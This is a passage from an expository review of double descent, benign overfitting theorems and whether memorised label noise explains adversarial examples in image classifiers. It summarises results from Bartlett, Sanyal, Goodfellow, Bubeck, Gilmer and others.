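Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute much of the peak to relying on a single trained network. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels and compared single networks with the averaged predictions of many networks, sampled roughly in proportion to how plausible the training data made them. The average had no pronounced peak. The contrast was sharpest when every label was random. The best prediction in that case gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss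 of 2.303, and the average matched that loss. Single networks near the threshold still made confident predictions and had a loss of 8.659, equivalent to giving the recorded label a probability below 0.0002.

Their sampling method also favours small weights, so regularisation may account for part of the improvement. Averaging ordinarily trained networks also helped, but with 20% label noise it took about 32 of them to remove the rise in error. Cheng and Spiegel still say that double descent in modern deep networks is not well understood.

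### A theorem on when noise does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved when the minimum-norm solution to a linear regression can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible.

Suppose each label is xᵀθ\* plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², where θ\* holds the best possible weights. Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along these directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ. The *excess error*, meaning the average squared error beyond what is unavoidable, is then

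R(θ̂) = (θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ\*)

A mistake in a weight therefore costs little if inputs hardly vary in that direction. The weak directions are a good place to hide noise, provided there are enough of them. Two *effective ranks* count the directions that remain after the strongest k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If the remaining directions are equally strong, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If one direction is much stronger than the rest, both ranks are close to 1. In between, r_k is the smaller of the two. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where n is the number of examples and b is a constant. The model learns the real pattern in the k\* strongest directions, and the remaining weak directions absorb the noise.

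If k\* is less than a fixed fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R(θ̂) ≤ c ‖θ\*‖² λ₁ max{ √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n) } + c log(1/δ) σ² ( k\*/n + n/R_{k\*} )

where c is another constant. The part with ‖θ\*‖² is the cost of seeing the real pattern through a limited sample. The part with σ² is the cost of fitting the noise, and Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected error is at least a constant times σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}), so the bound on the noise is tight apart from constants. If k\* is too large, the noise always costs at least a fixed share of σ².

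Overfitting is harmless if three ratios go to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. The first is r₀/n, where r₀ is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. The second is k\*/n, the number of strong directions per example. The third is n/R_{k\*}, the number of examples per weak direction, so weak directions must far outnumber examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones. Leaving out constants, the noise adds

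10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02

of its variance to the error. With only 2,000 weak directions it adds

10/1,000 + 1,000/2,000 = 0.51

Both models have more parameters than examples and fit every label, but doing so adds about 25 times as much error in the smaller model. The smaller model meets the rank condition only if b is at most 2. If b is larger, under the theorem the added error is still at least a fixed share of σ². Having slightly more parameters than examples is therefore not enough to keep the added error small.

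Bartlett describes a model that fits every training example as the sum of a simple part that makes the predictions and a spiky part that fits the noise. The spiky part is useless for prediction but does little harm on average.

It is less clear how often real data meet the conditions. With infinitely many directions and fixed variances, the variances must shrink at almost exactly one rate. For example, if λ_k is proportional to k^(−α) times a power of the logarithm, only α = 1 works. The conditions are much easier to meet in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples and a little variation in every direction. The choice of norm also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the same criteria for the usual norm, but shows that for some other norms, whether overfitting is harmless can depend strongly on whether the data are normally distributed.

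The theorem does not directly apply to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but even then they violate the assumption that the inputs are built from independent components. Chatterji, Frei and Bartlett later proved a version for classification by two-layer networks, which Bartlett presents in the same slides. The proof assumes, among other things, that the number of input dimensions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. Ignoring constants, each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would need 2.5 billion input values, but each has only 3,072. The result may hold without this condition, but the proof does not come close to covering ordinary image classifiers.

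### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Noise can also do moderate harm. In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues divided the possible outcomes of interpolating noisy data into three classes, based on how average error changes as the dataset grows. Overfitting is *benign* if average error approaches the best possible, *tempered* if it levels off above that, and *catastrophic* if it becomes as bad as guessing or grows without limit. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives the nearest-neighbour method as the standard tempered case, since its error levels off at about twice the minimum. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) places the peak of double descent in the catastrophic class.

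Image classifiers trained to zero training error appear to be tempered. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels, test error rose with the share of random labels but stayed below the error rate of random guessing. A benign method with enough data would have kept predicting correctly, because the correct label was still the most common one for each kind of picture. This evidence comes from a dataset of fixed size, whereas "benign" and "tempered" describe what happens as data grow. Kubo and colleagues call their largest network's final state benign, but they mean only that it predicted well again after fitting the noise.

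"Catastrophic" in this classification describes average error, not errors on single inputs such as the panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon. A network whose overfitting is benign in Mallinar and colleagues' sense can still fail catastrophically on single inputs like that one.

### Whether deep learning needed a new theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nothing in this story is peculiar to neural networks. Physicists and statisticians described double descent from 1989 onwards, and it occurs in linear models and random forests. Wilson's unifying idea is the *soft inductive bias*. Instead of limiting which functions a model can represent, the designer lets it represent almost anything and builds in a preference for simple functions. One example is a polynomial of high degree J trained to minimise

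loss = misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ. The penalty grows with the degree, so the model uses low powers where they suffice and high powers only for what is left over. Wilson shows that a polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty describes structured data sensibly, yet can fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, also reproduced Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels.

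Wilson also argues that long-standing theory explains why such models work. If P(h) is the probability assigned to a function h before seeing any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true error ≤ training error + √( (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n )

If P favours functions with short descriptions, a network that compresses well has a guaranteed upper limit on its error, however many parameters it has. For one network with millions of parameters, this limit is 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and holds with 95% probability.

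The guarantee is much weaker for a network that has memorised noise, because a full description of the network has to include the noise. If a random fifth of CIFAR-10's training labels are wrong, recording the mistakes takes about 68,000 bits. With that many bits, the formula cannot guarantee an error below about 69% on similarly noisy labels, even if training error is zero. Random guessing would give 90% error. The older theory correctly implies that more noise makes predictions worse, but in this form it does not explain why networks that have memorised errors predict as well as they do.

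On the other side, Zhang and colleagues still maintained in 2021 that deep learning requires rethinking generalisation, and Bartlett and colleagues called benign overfitting one of the field's key mysteries. Lavie and colleagues write that the scale of modern models produces new phenomena that demand "dedicated study and possibly new theories". Yet they explain double descent with a polynomial very like Wilson's, in which the minimum-norm solution fits the low-degree terms first. The two sides largely agree about linear models but disagree about how much of the explanation applies to deep networks, where nobody specifies a penalty and the preference for simple functions must have another source.

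OpenAI's summary of Nakkiran and colleagues' work attributes the preference for simple solutions to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, "for reasons we don't yet understand". Wilson doubts that the method matters much. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and found that it predicted new data about as well as a trained network did. This suggests that, among the settings that fit, good solutions outnumber bad ones. But Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger preference for simple solutions. He makes a good case that many kinds of model can fit their training data closely and still predict well, but no theory yet identifies in advance which deep networks will do so.

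### Good average predictions with large worst-case errors

Ranade and Sahai's paper further weakens the link between training error and average accuracy. It studies a linear problem in which one direction determines the label and many nuisance directions carry no information about it. Suppose the informative direction has variance 100, there are 1,000 nuisance directions of variance 1, and the model is trained on one example, with the label 1. On a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1, the minimum-norm model that fits the example exactly has a test error of 0.83. Multiplying its weights by ten makes it answer 10 on the training example but cuts the test error to 0.09. The exact fit does worse because nuisance directions make up most of the example, which leaves far too little weight on the informative direction.

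The effect persists with more data. With 50,000 nuisance directions, the exact fit needs 500 examples to reduce test error to about 0.25, while the best combination of the training inputs needs about 15. Ranade and Sahai call this effect *benign misfitting*. Their setting is deliberately artificial, with no label noise and with nuisance parts at right angles to one another. They also show that a nonlinear method can avoid the misfit.

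In the same setting, they also found that achieving low test error can take fewer examples than achieving low sensitivity to an adversary. A good predictor still puts some weight on the nuisance directions. The contributions from these directions mostly cancel on random inputs, but an adversary can shift an input so that they all add up.

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem also leaves large errors on chosen inputs possible, because it bounds only average error. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, let the strong directions have variance 1 and the weak ones 0.0001. Fitting the noise through the weak directions then adds only about 0.01σ² to the average squared error, a typical error of 0.1σ, but it leaves weights in those directions with a combined length of about 10σ. Shifting an input by 0.1 in the direction of those weights, about 2% of a typical input's length, changes the prediction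 by σ, ten times the typical error from the same source. Random inputs vary so little in that direction that the effect on average error is small, but an adversary can choose that shift every time.

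## How memorised label errors create small regions of wrong answers

The second premise of the overfitting argument, that close fitting creates unstable regions, is strongest when some training labels are wrong. As in the graph-paper example, a model that interpolates has to be wrong at each mislabelled point, and it is usually wrong in a small region around it. How much this helps an adversary depends on how many inputs have such a region nearby.

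### How often a wrong label lies within reach

Call the set of inputs that an adversary could turn a given picture into its neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood holds a share m of the data, there are n training examples, and each has an independent chance q of carrying a wrong label. The neighbourhood then contains nqm mislabelled examples on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is

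1 − (1 − qm)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−nqm)

With 1% of labels wrong and a neighbourhood that holds 0.1% of the data, the chance rises quickly as the dataset grows:

| Training examples | Mislabelled examples expected nearby | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The calculation assumes that the model fits every label exactly, that errors are equally common in all kinds of example, and that the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood. It also assumes that m isn't very small, which is the weakest assumption for images. If the neighbourhood held only a billionth of the data, a set of a million examples would include a wrong label there about once in 100,000 cases.

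More data has the opposite effect on a model that averages over the noise, making it less likely to be wrong. With 50,000 examples, the neighbourhood contains about 50, and typically none or one is mislabelled, so a model that goes with the majority is almost never wrong there. Wrong labels therefore create this danger only when the model memorises them.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) constructed a problem in which the rules a model can express determine whether it can memorise wrong training labels. The inputs lie close to whole numbers on a line, and the correct label depends on whether certain binary digits of the nearest whole number include an odd number of ones. A model that can only express rules of this kind cannot fit the wrong labels. With enough data, the rule that fits best is exactly right and withstands any shift in the input smaller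 than a quarter. A model that assigns labels to intervals of the line can fit every wrong label and still have zero test error, but every such model with zero training error has an adversarial error of at least 10%.

### From the calculation to a theorem

Sanyal and colleagues also turned the neighbourhood argument into a theorem about every interpolating classifier, whatever its design. Suppose that k balls of radius ρ together hold a share c₁ of the data, that each ball holds at least c₂/k of the data, and that all the inputs in a ball belong to one class. If the noise rate is q and the number of training examples satisfies

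n ≥ (k / (q c₂)) · ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case error for shifts of up to 2ρ is at least c₁. For 1,000 equal balls that hold all the data, 1% label noise and 99% confidence, n comes to about 1.15 million. At that point every ball is likely to contain a wrong label, so an adversary can make the classifier fail on every input.

Real images may not fall into a modest number of single-class balls. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) drops that assumption. Its theorem uses the *covering number* N, the smallest number of balls of radius half the adversary's reach needed to cover all possible inputs. With at least (8N/q) · ln(2N/δ) training examples, there is a probability of 1 − δ that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable.

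Because the theorem is so general, it requires a huge N, about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples for MNIST when each pixel can change by up to 0.2. But in experiments with only 50,000 MNIST images, worst-case error already rises with label noise.

Even if real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, covering does not seem to explain the results that Paleka and Sanyal checked for a CIFAR-10 network. The network's worst-case error reached 80% at a shift of 0.004 when 10% of labels were wrong, and at 0.001 when 70% were. If covering explained this, the sevenfold increase in wrong labels would have to offset the fourfold decrease in shift size, so 4ᵏ = 7, where k is the number of dimensions in which the images vary. That makes k about 1.4, which is implausibly low for photographs.

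Without further assumptions, no proof can show that fitting a realistic number of noisy labels makes every classifier vulnerable to small attacks. Paleka and Sanyal show that for points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and still resist almost all such attacks. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. Points in so many dimensions lie far apart, so a classifier can confine each wrong answer to a small region that few inputs can reach. Label noise makes ordinary networks vulnerable with far fewer examples, so they must be spreading wrong answers over larger regions than fitting the noise requires.

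### The shape of the region around a wrong label

How far a wrong answer spreads depends on how a model fills the gaps between its training points. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In a triangle whose corners are training examples, one of them mislabelled, the nearest-neighbour method is wrong on about a third of the area. Drawing a flat surface through the three labels and rounding is wrong on a quarter. In the d-dimensional equivalent, the shares are about 1/d and exactly 1/2ᵈ, so in 20 dimensions the second method is wrong on less than a millionth of the volume. Its wrong region still reaches halfway to each of the other corners, however many dimensions there are. Such a region hardly affects the average error on random inputs, but an adversary can reach it by moving an input straight towards the mislabelled corner.

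Paleka and Sanyal suggest another shape, which could explain why so few wrong labels are enough to make real networks vulnerable. In their example, all the data lie on a horizontal line. A classifier can enclose a mislabelled point in a region shaped like the letter T, which touches the line only at that point but spreads out above it. The classifier is correct on every training and test input except the mislabelled one, but a small upward push moves many inputs into the wide top of the T. If the tops are wide enough, a handful of wrong labels can make most of the line vulnerable. A classifier that instead puts a tiny interval around each mislabelled point fits the same data but is vulnerable on only a small part of the line. The example doesn't establish that trained networks form T-shaped regions, though it agrees with earlier findings that adversarial examples often lie off the surface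 that contains natural images.

Ordinary models have difficulty producing the narrow spike. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies *kernel regression*, which predicts by adding up bumps centred on the training points. It proves that, in a fixed number of dimensions, if such a model fits noise without steep slopes, its average error stays above the minimum by at least a constant multiple of the noise variance, however much data it gets. The same holds for very wide networks with standard ReLU units (which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise) when those networks behave like kernel methods.

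To make overfitting benign in few dimensions, Haas and colleagues add a second, very narrow bump at each training point. The broad bumps learn the pattern and the narrow ones absorb the noise. For a neural network, the equivalent is a tiny ripple added to what each unit computes:

ReLU(x) + 0.014 · sin(100x + π/4)

In one experiment, a network with 20,000 hidden units was trained on 15 noisy points around a circle. With plain ReLU units, it fitted the noise too smoothly and predicted badly between the points. When a ripple was added to the ReLU, the network fitted every point through sharp spikes and came close to the best possible test error. Removing the ripple from the trained network left the smooth pattern.

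This supports the second premise more strongly than the mere existence of wrong answers does. In a fixed number of dimensions, a kernel model that memorises noise either spreads it out, which lowers average accuracy, or confines it to steep spikes, which require a large Lipschitz constant.

Trained image classifiers seem to tend to spread a memorised label error over the surrounding inputs. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* measured how sharply networks fit their training labels by applying progressively stronger realistic changes to each training image, such as small shifts and different colours. Networks just large enough to fit every training label fitted both correct and wrong labels sharply. Much larger ones predicted the wrong labels smoothly and confidently over large volumes around the mislabelled images. "Spike" is therefore a poor description of the errors in these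 larger networks, at least along realistic changes to an image, and smoothness does not protect against wrong answers when the network has fitted a wrong label.

### Low average error with unlimited worst-case error

For linear models the effect can be calculated. The theorem on benign overfitting gives conditions under which the minimum-norm solution fits noisy labels at almost no cost to average error. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, took the same setting and let an adversary move each input by a distance α. The most harmful direction is along the model's own weights θ̂, so

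adversarial error ≥ α² ‖θ̂‖² + excess average error

Up to a constant factor, the squared length of the weights is at least nσ² divided by the total variance of the weak directions that absorb the noise. In the earlier example with 100,000 weak directions, it is about 100σ². As the amount of data grows under the benign conditions, average error approaches the minimum, but adversarial error grows without limit for any fixed α unless the noise shrinks fast enough. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks that stay close to their starting weights.

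This result depends on the noise. Without it, the minimum-norm solution is the projection of the true weights onto the directions that the training examples span, so it is never longer than the true weights. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise (2021)* finds that minimum-norm solutions have higher adversarial error than regularised ones even without noise. But Hao and Zhang point out that the harm in that setting is mild, comparable to what an adversary could do to the true function.

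Weight decay shortens θ̂, but Hao and Zhang show that under further conditions, no amount of it keeps adversarial error bounded while letting average error fall as fast as it does without weight decay. These conditions require the real pattern to spread over many directions of slowly decreasing variance. If a few strong directions carry nearly all of the pattern, a model can keep those, discard the rest and do well on both measures.

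Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, removed the dependence on linear models and on one method of fitting. They asked how well the best possible method could do if it had to come within δ of every training label, when the true function has smoothness β and an adversary can move inputs by r. Apart from constants, its worst-case squared error is at least

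r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ]

In the third term, ξᵢ is the noise in training label i, the maximum runs over the training points within reach of an input, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The first two terms apply to every method, while the third comes from fitting the noise. If δ is large enough for the method to ignore most of the noise, the third term is negligible and near-interpolation does no harm. If δ is zero, the adversary can move each input to the noisiest training point nearby.

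More data then makes the third term larger. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the largest of 10 errors is typically about 1.8σ and the largest of 1,000 about 3.4σ. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Their result has the same weakness as the neighbourhood calculation, because their inputs are spread fairly evenly over a cube of fixed dimension. With thousands of pixels and small shifts, almost no training points would lie within reach of an input unless the images were concentrated on a much smaller set.

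Memorised noise does not always do much harm. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that linear classifiers can fit noisy data under adversarial training and still reach nearly the lowest possible worst-case error if the alterations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider this consistent with their own result because it applies when the noise level is low.

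### Experiments with added and natural label errors

Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a toy problem made from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They created 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one image or the other, and flipped a share of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, examples of the same digit were so alike that the network couldn't single out the mislabelled ones and didn't fit them. Both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network memorised the wrong labels, and for a range of noise rates its adversarial error jumped while its test error remained close to zero.

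In the network's last internal layer, most of the altered images that fooled the network sat close to mislabelled training examples of the other class, as the theory predicts. In a network trained on all ten digits of MNIST, adversarial error also rose much faster than test error as the researchers randomised more labels.

Standard datasets contain label errors. Sanyal and colleagues inspected the training images whose labels adversarially trained networks did not fit, and found that some of these labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were mistaken. Ordinary networks had fitted the mistaken labels. In a controlled experiment, they randomised 15% of MNIST's labels. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 had been randomised.

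The randomised labels covered 15% of MNIST, or 9,000 images, and the adversarially trained network still fitted almost nine in ten of them, so it only partly resisted the noise. The same resistance also keeps such networks from fitting unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of cat, which lowers their accuracy on similar test images.

Random label errors may be a poor stand-in for the mistakes people make. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to interpolate CIFAR-10 using the majority vote of three human labels per image. About 9% of the resulting labels were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, whereas uniformly random errors at the same rate clearly reduced robustness. On CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong, random errors were again more harmful than human ones.

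The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 had higher *memorisation scores*, which measure how much worse a network does on an image if it never trained on it. An image with a high score is unlike the others, so few ordinary inputs lie near it. This contradicts the assumption that label errors are equally common in all kinds of example. If the 1% of wrong labels in the table's example were all in sparsely populated parts of the data, a typical photograph could have no wrong label near it, even with a million examples.

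### The argument that excess capacity is the main cause

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, make a broader case for overfitting as an explanation, which doesn't depend on wrong labels. They argue that networks have kept gaining unregularised capacity, meaning the range of functions they can represent, while common datasets haven't grown larger or more varied. The training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and nothing constrains what a high-capacity network does in the rest. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because test images closely resemble training images.

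Memorised label errors can also help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Many researchers took this as evidence against overfitting because they assumed that each network would overfit in its own random way. Galloway and colleagues reply that oversized networks trained on the same data by the same procedure can overfit alike. For example, two networks that interpolate the same training set are wrong at exactly the same mislabelled points. Levine's prediction that separately trained networks should have quite different adversarial examples therefore doesn't follow from overfitting alone. The reply is less convincing for networks trained on different images, which have no mislabelled examples in common.

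Their experiments support regularisation more clearly than they support the claim about capacity. They started from random noise and altered it until a network classified it as a digit. An undefended MNIST network and two adversarially trained ones were 100% confident about pictures that were mostly unrecognisable. For a small network with strong weight decay, the pictures looked like digits, and the network's confidence in the reported examples was only 35% to 52%.

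For CIFAR-10, they trained a three-layer network with weight decay and 1.5% as many parameters as a leading robust network of the time. It classified about 40% of images correctly under attack, compared with 45.8% for the larger network, but only 56% of unaltered images. They also trained the small network adversarially, so we can't attribute its robustness to its size or weight decay alone.

Other results in the same paper are evidence against capacity as the main cause. Storing each number with fewer bits reduces what a network can represent. In a simple model that distinguished threes from sevens, going from 32 bits to 8 raised accuracy under attack from 81.1% to 84.8%, but with one or two bits it was never above 67%. On ImageNet, cutting a network's weights and activations from 32 bits to 1 raised its ordinary error from 38.8% to 59.6%, while its error under the weakest attack fell only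 from 97.9% to 96.8%. Galloway and colleagues suggest that the 32-bit network's extra accuracy was overfitting, because it vanished under attack. The figures are at least as consistent with capacity making little difference to robustness.

### Whether clean labels or early stopping remove the instability

The human-label experiment suggests that memorised errors are not the main cause of adversarial examples. Training on about 4,500 human mistakes left a CIFAR-10 network nearly as robust as before, so correcting the mistakes already in the dataset is unlikely to change much. Sanyal and colleagues likewise conclude that removing noisy labels is not enough, and that networks in practice are much more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would make them. The classifier of concentric spheres had adversarial examples even though its training data contained no wrong labels.

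Stopping training early reduces adversarial examples when label noise causes them, because networks fit wrong labels later than correct ones. In the two-image toy problem, the network had learned a good boundary by iteration 20 without fitting the flipped labels. Adversarial examples were much rarer then than at iteration 160, when the network had memorised all the flipped labels. But early stopping can't fix a boundary that runs too close to the data from the start.

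Sanyal and colleagues show how such a boundary can arise with clean data. They arrange clusters of two classes so that a straight line can separate them only by passing close to some points. A checkerboard rule fits equally well and leaves a wide margin. In their experiments with similar clusters, ordinary training produced boundaries that were too simple to be robust.

They then trained a network on CIFAR-100's 100 detailed classes and added up its outputs to predict the classes' broader groups. This network withstood attacks of every tested size better than one trained directly on the broad groups. Both networks learned from the same images and nobody had corrected a label, so the improvement came from training the network on finer distinctions.

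## Causes of instability other than overfitting

Researchers have found the instability attributed to overfitting in linear classifiers too small to memorise their data, and even in untrained networks. Models can therefore fail catastrophically without fitting their data closely. This contradicts the third premise of the overfitting argument, that the unstable regions created by close fitting cause the catastrophic failures seen in practice.

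### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. A linear function multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is +1 or −1, and the inputs vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Most of the terms cancel, so the output is typically about √10,000 = 100 in size. An adversary who knows the weights can add 0.05 to every input with weight +1 and subtract 0.05 from every input with weight −1. Each change is only a twentieth of the input's usual variation, but they all move the output in the same direction, by a total of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel and move it by about 5.

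In general, if n inputs have weights of average size m and an adversary can change each input by ε, the adversary can move the output by εmn. If the example had only 100 inputs, the attack would move the output by 5, compared with a typical output size of 10. The damage comes from the number of inputs, and the calculation does not use training data.

Deep networks are not linear functions, but designers choose units such as ReLUs that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. To test whether linearity is enough to cause instability, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked softmax regression, one of the simplest classifiers, on MNIST. It computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each of the ten digits. It has 7,850 parameters, about one for every eight training images, so it can memorise very little. They changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that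 raised the loss. People can still read digits altered by that much, but the classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deep network under the same attack got 89.4% wrong, with 97.6% confidence. The softmax result contradicts Levine's prediction from the overfitting view that simple models with few parameters should not have the problem.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" traced a network's output as an image was moved further in the adversarial direction. The wrong answers formed one continuous stretch. This fits a nearly linear function well, and it is hard to reconcile with Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered as finely as the rational numbers.

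Linearity could also explain *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another. Transfer occurs between networks with different designs, and even between networks that were trained on different images and so share no memorised label errors. The second network often gives the same wrong answer as the first. Goodfellow and colleagues propose that all these networks resemble a linear classifier trained on the same kind of data, and that different samples of the data lead to nearly the same linear weights.

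Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity explains why different models make the same mistakes on adversarial examples, using examples made for a deep network on MNIST. When softmax regression, a linear classifier, also misclassified an example, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs near certain stored points and is therefore far from linear. They acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

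If the fragility came from accidents of training, each network would be fragile in its own way, and the average of several should be much more robust. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of this with twelve networks that differed only in their random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The combined classifier still got 91.1% of images wrong when the attack targeted all twelve, and 87.9% when it targeted just one. The test doesn't rule out errors that all twelve memorised from their shared training images, but it does rule out random variation between training runs as the main cause of the fragility.

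Linearity alone can't explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) includes the task of telling all-white images from all-black ones. Each image has 3,072 pixels, either all close to +1 or all close to −1. The sum of the pixels is a linear function, and its sign gives the right answer even if an adversary moves every pixel by almost 0.9. The sum is robust because the pixels all carry the same signal, so its usual magnitude is near 3,072 rather than √3,072. A linear function is fragile only if its weights favour patterns that hardly vary in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument explains how small changes add up, but not why trained networks rely on such patterns.

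Networks are also only roughly linear. On an exactly linear function, one step along the gradient is the best possible attack. But Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) point out in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that networks trained to resist single-step attacks still fail when the attacker takes several steps and recalculates the direction each time.

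### Networks that nobody has trained

The main subject of Bubeck and colleagues' paper is networks with random weights. Such a network has fitted no data, so it cannot have overfitted. Theirs has d inputs and k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ · x)

Each wₗ is a random vector of length about 1, each aₗ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is the function each unit applies. The network's answer is the sign of f(x).

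For an input with d values and length √d, Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the output and its gradient (how steeply the output changes) both have a size of about 1. They also prove that the gradient stays almost the same until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d. The network is therefore almost linear near the input, and a single step of roughly constant length is enough to change the output's sign. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length, or about 2% for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, ignoring constants.

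For ReLU units, the proof covers widths from somewhat above the input dimension to almost exponential in it. In experiments with one hidden layer, a single step changed the output's sign for every input tested once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50. The search allowed large steps, longer than the input itself at the smallest sizes. The average step needed is stronger evidence that widening these networks did not make them more stable, because it stayed roughly constant as the input dimension and the width grew.

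*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to many other kinds of unit. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extend it to networks of any fixed depth whose layers do not differ too much in width. The relative change needed still shrinks as 1/√d, with a constant that grows with depth. Extremely deep random networks are an exception because their output is nearly the same for every input.

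An untrained network hasn't learned to classify anything, so an "adversarial example" for it is only a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output. Training pushes the outputs for different classes apart, which could in principle make the changes needed much larger. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones. Their theorem doesn't explain the misclassified panda, but it shows that networks are unstable before they have seen any data. Overfitting therefore isn't needed to create the instability, and what still needs explaining is why ordinary training fails to remove it.

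### Rare errors in many dimensions

In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with two concentric spheres, errors lay close to typical points although random testing found none. The researchers also proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this task must have errors nearby. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, which has radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

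Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most 0.10, and an error rate of 1 in 10 million gives at most 0.23. To double the second figure, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10²⁵.

The errors on a sphere are as far as possible from the other points when they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, almost all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, whichever pole one picks. Even a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches to within about 0.1 of the equator, so nearly every point on the sphere is close to the cap.

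Sixty networks trained on the task came close to this limit, meaning their errors were about as far away as geometry allows for their error rates. They included an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and a much simpler "quadratic" network, which squares the values in its single hidden layer and adds them up. The large network did no worse than the simple one by this measure. Nearby errors therefore don't show that a network's function is erratic.

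The quadratic network also shows how a model can be almost perfectly accurate and still wrong in most directions. Its decision rule amounts to checking whether

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all the α's lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 1 in 10²⁰. On a random point, the α's that are too high and those that are too low cancel out. An adversary can move the point along the directions where they are too high.

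The same network found a perfect solution when it had unlimited data, so one could call this overfitting. But the network also became unstable when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and kept training it. The worst-case loss rose sharply, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps, while the average loss on new points kept falling. In textbook overfitting, that average loss would rise.

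The number of dimensions made a large difference. The search found no errors in ReLU networks of the same type trained in fewer than 100 dimensions. The nearest errors were about 0.7 away in 100 dimensions and about 0.18 away in 500.

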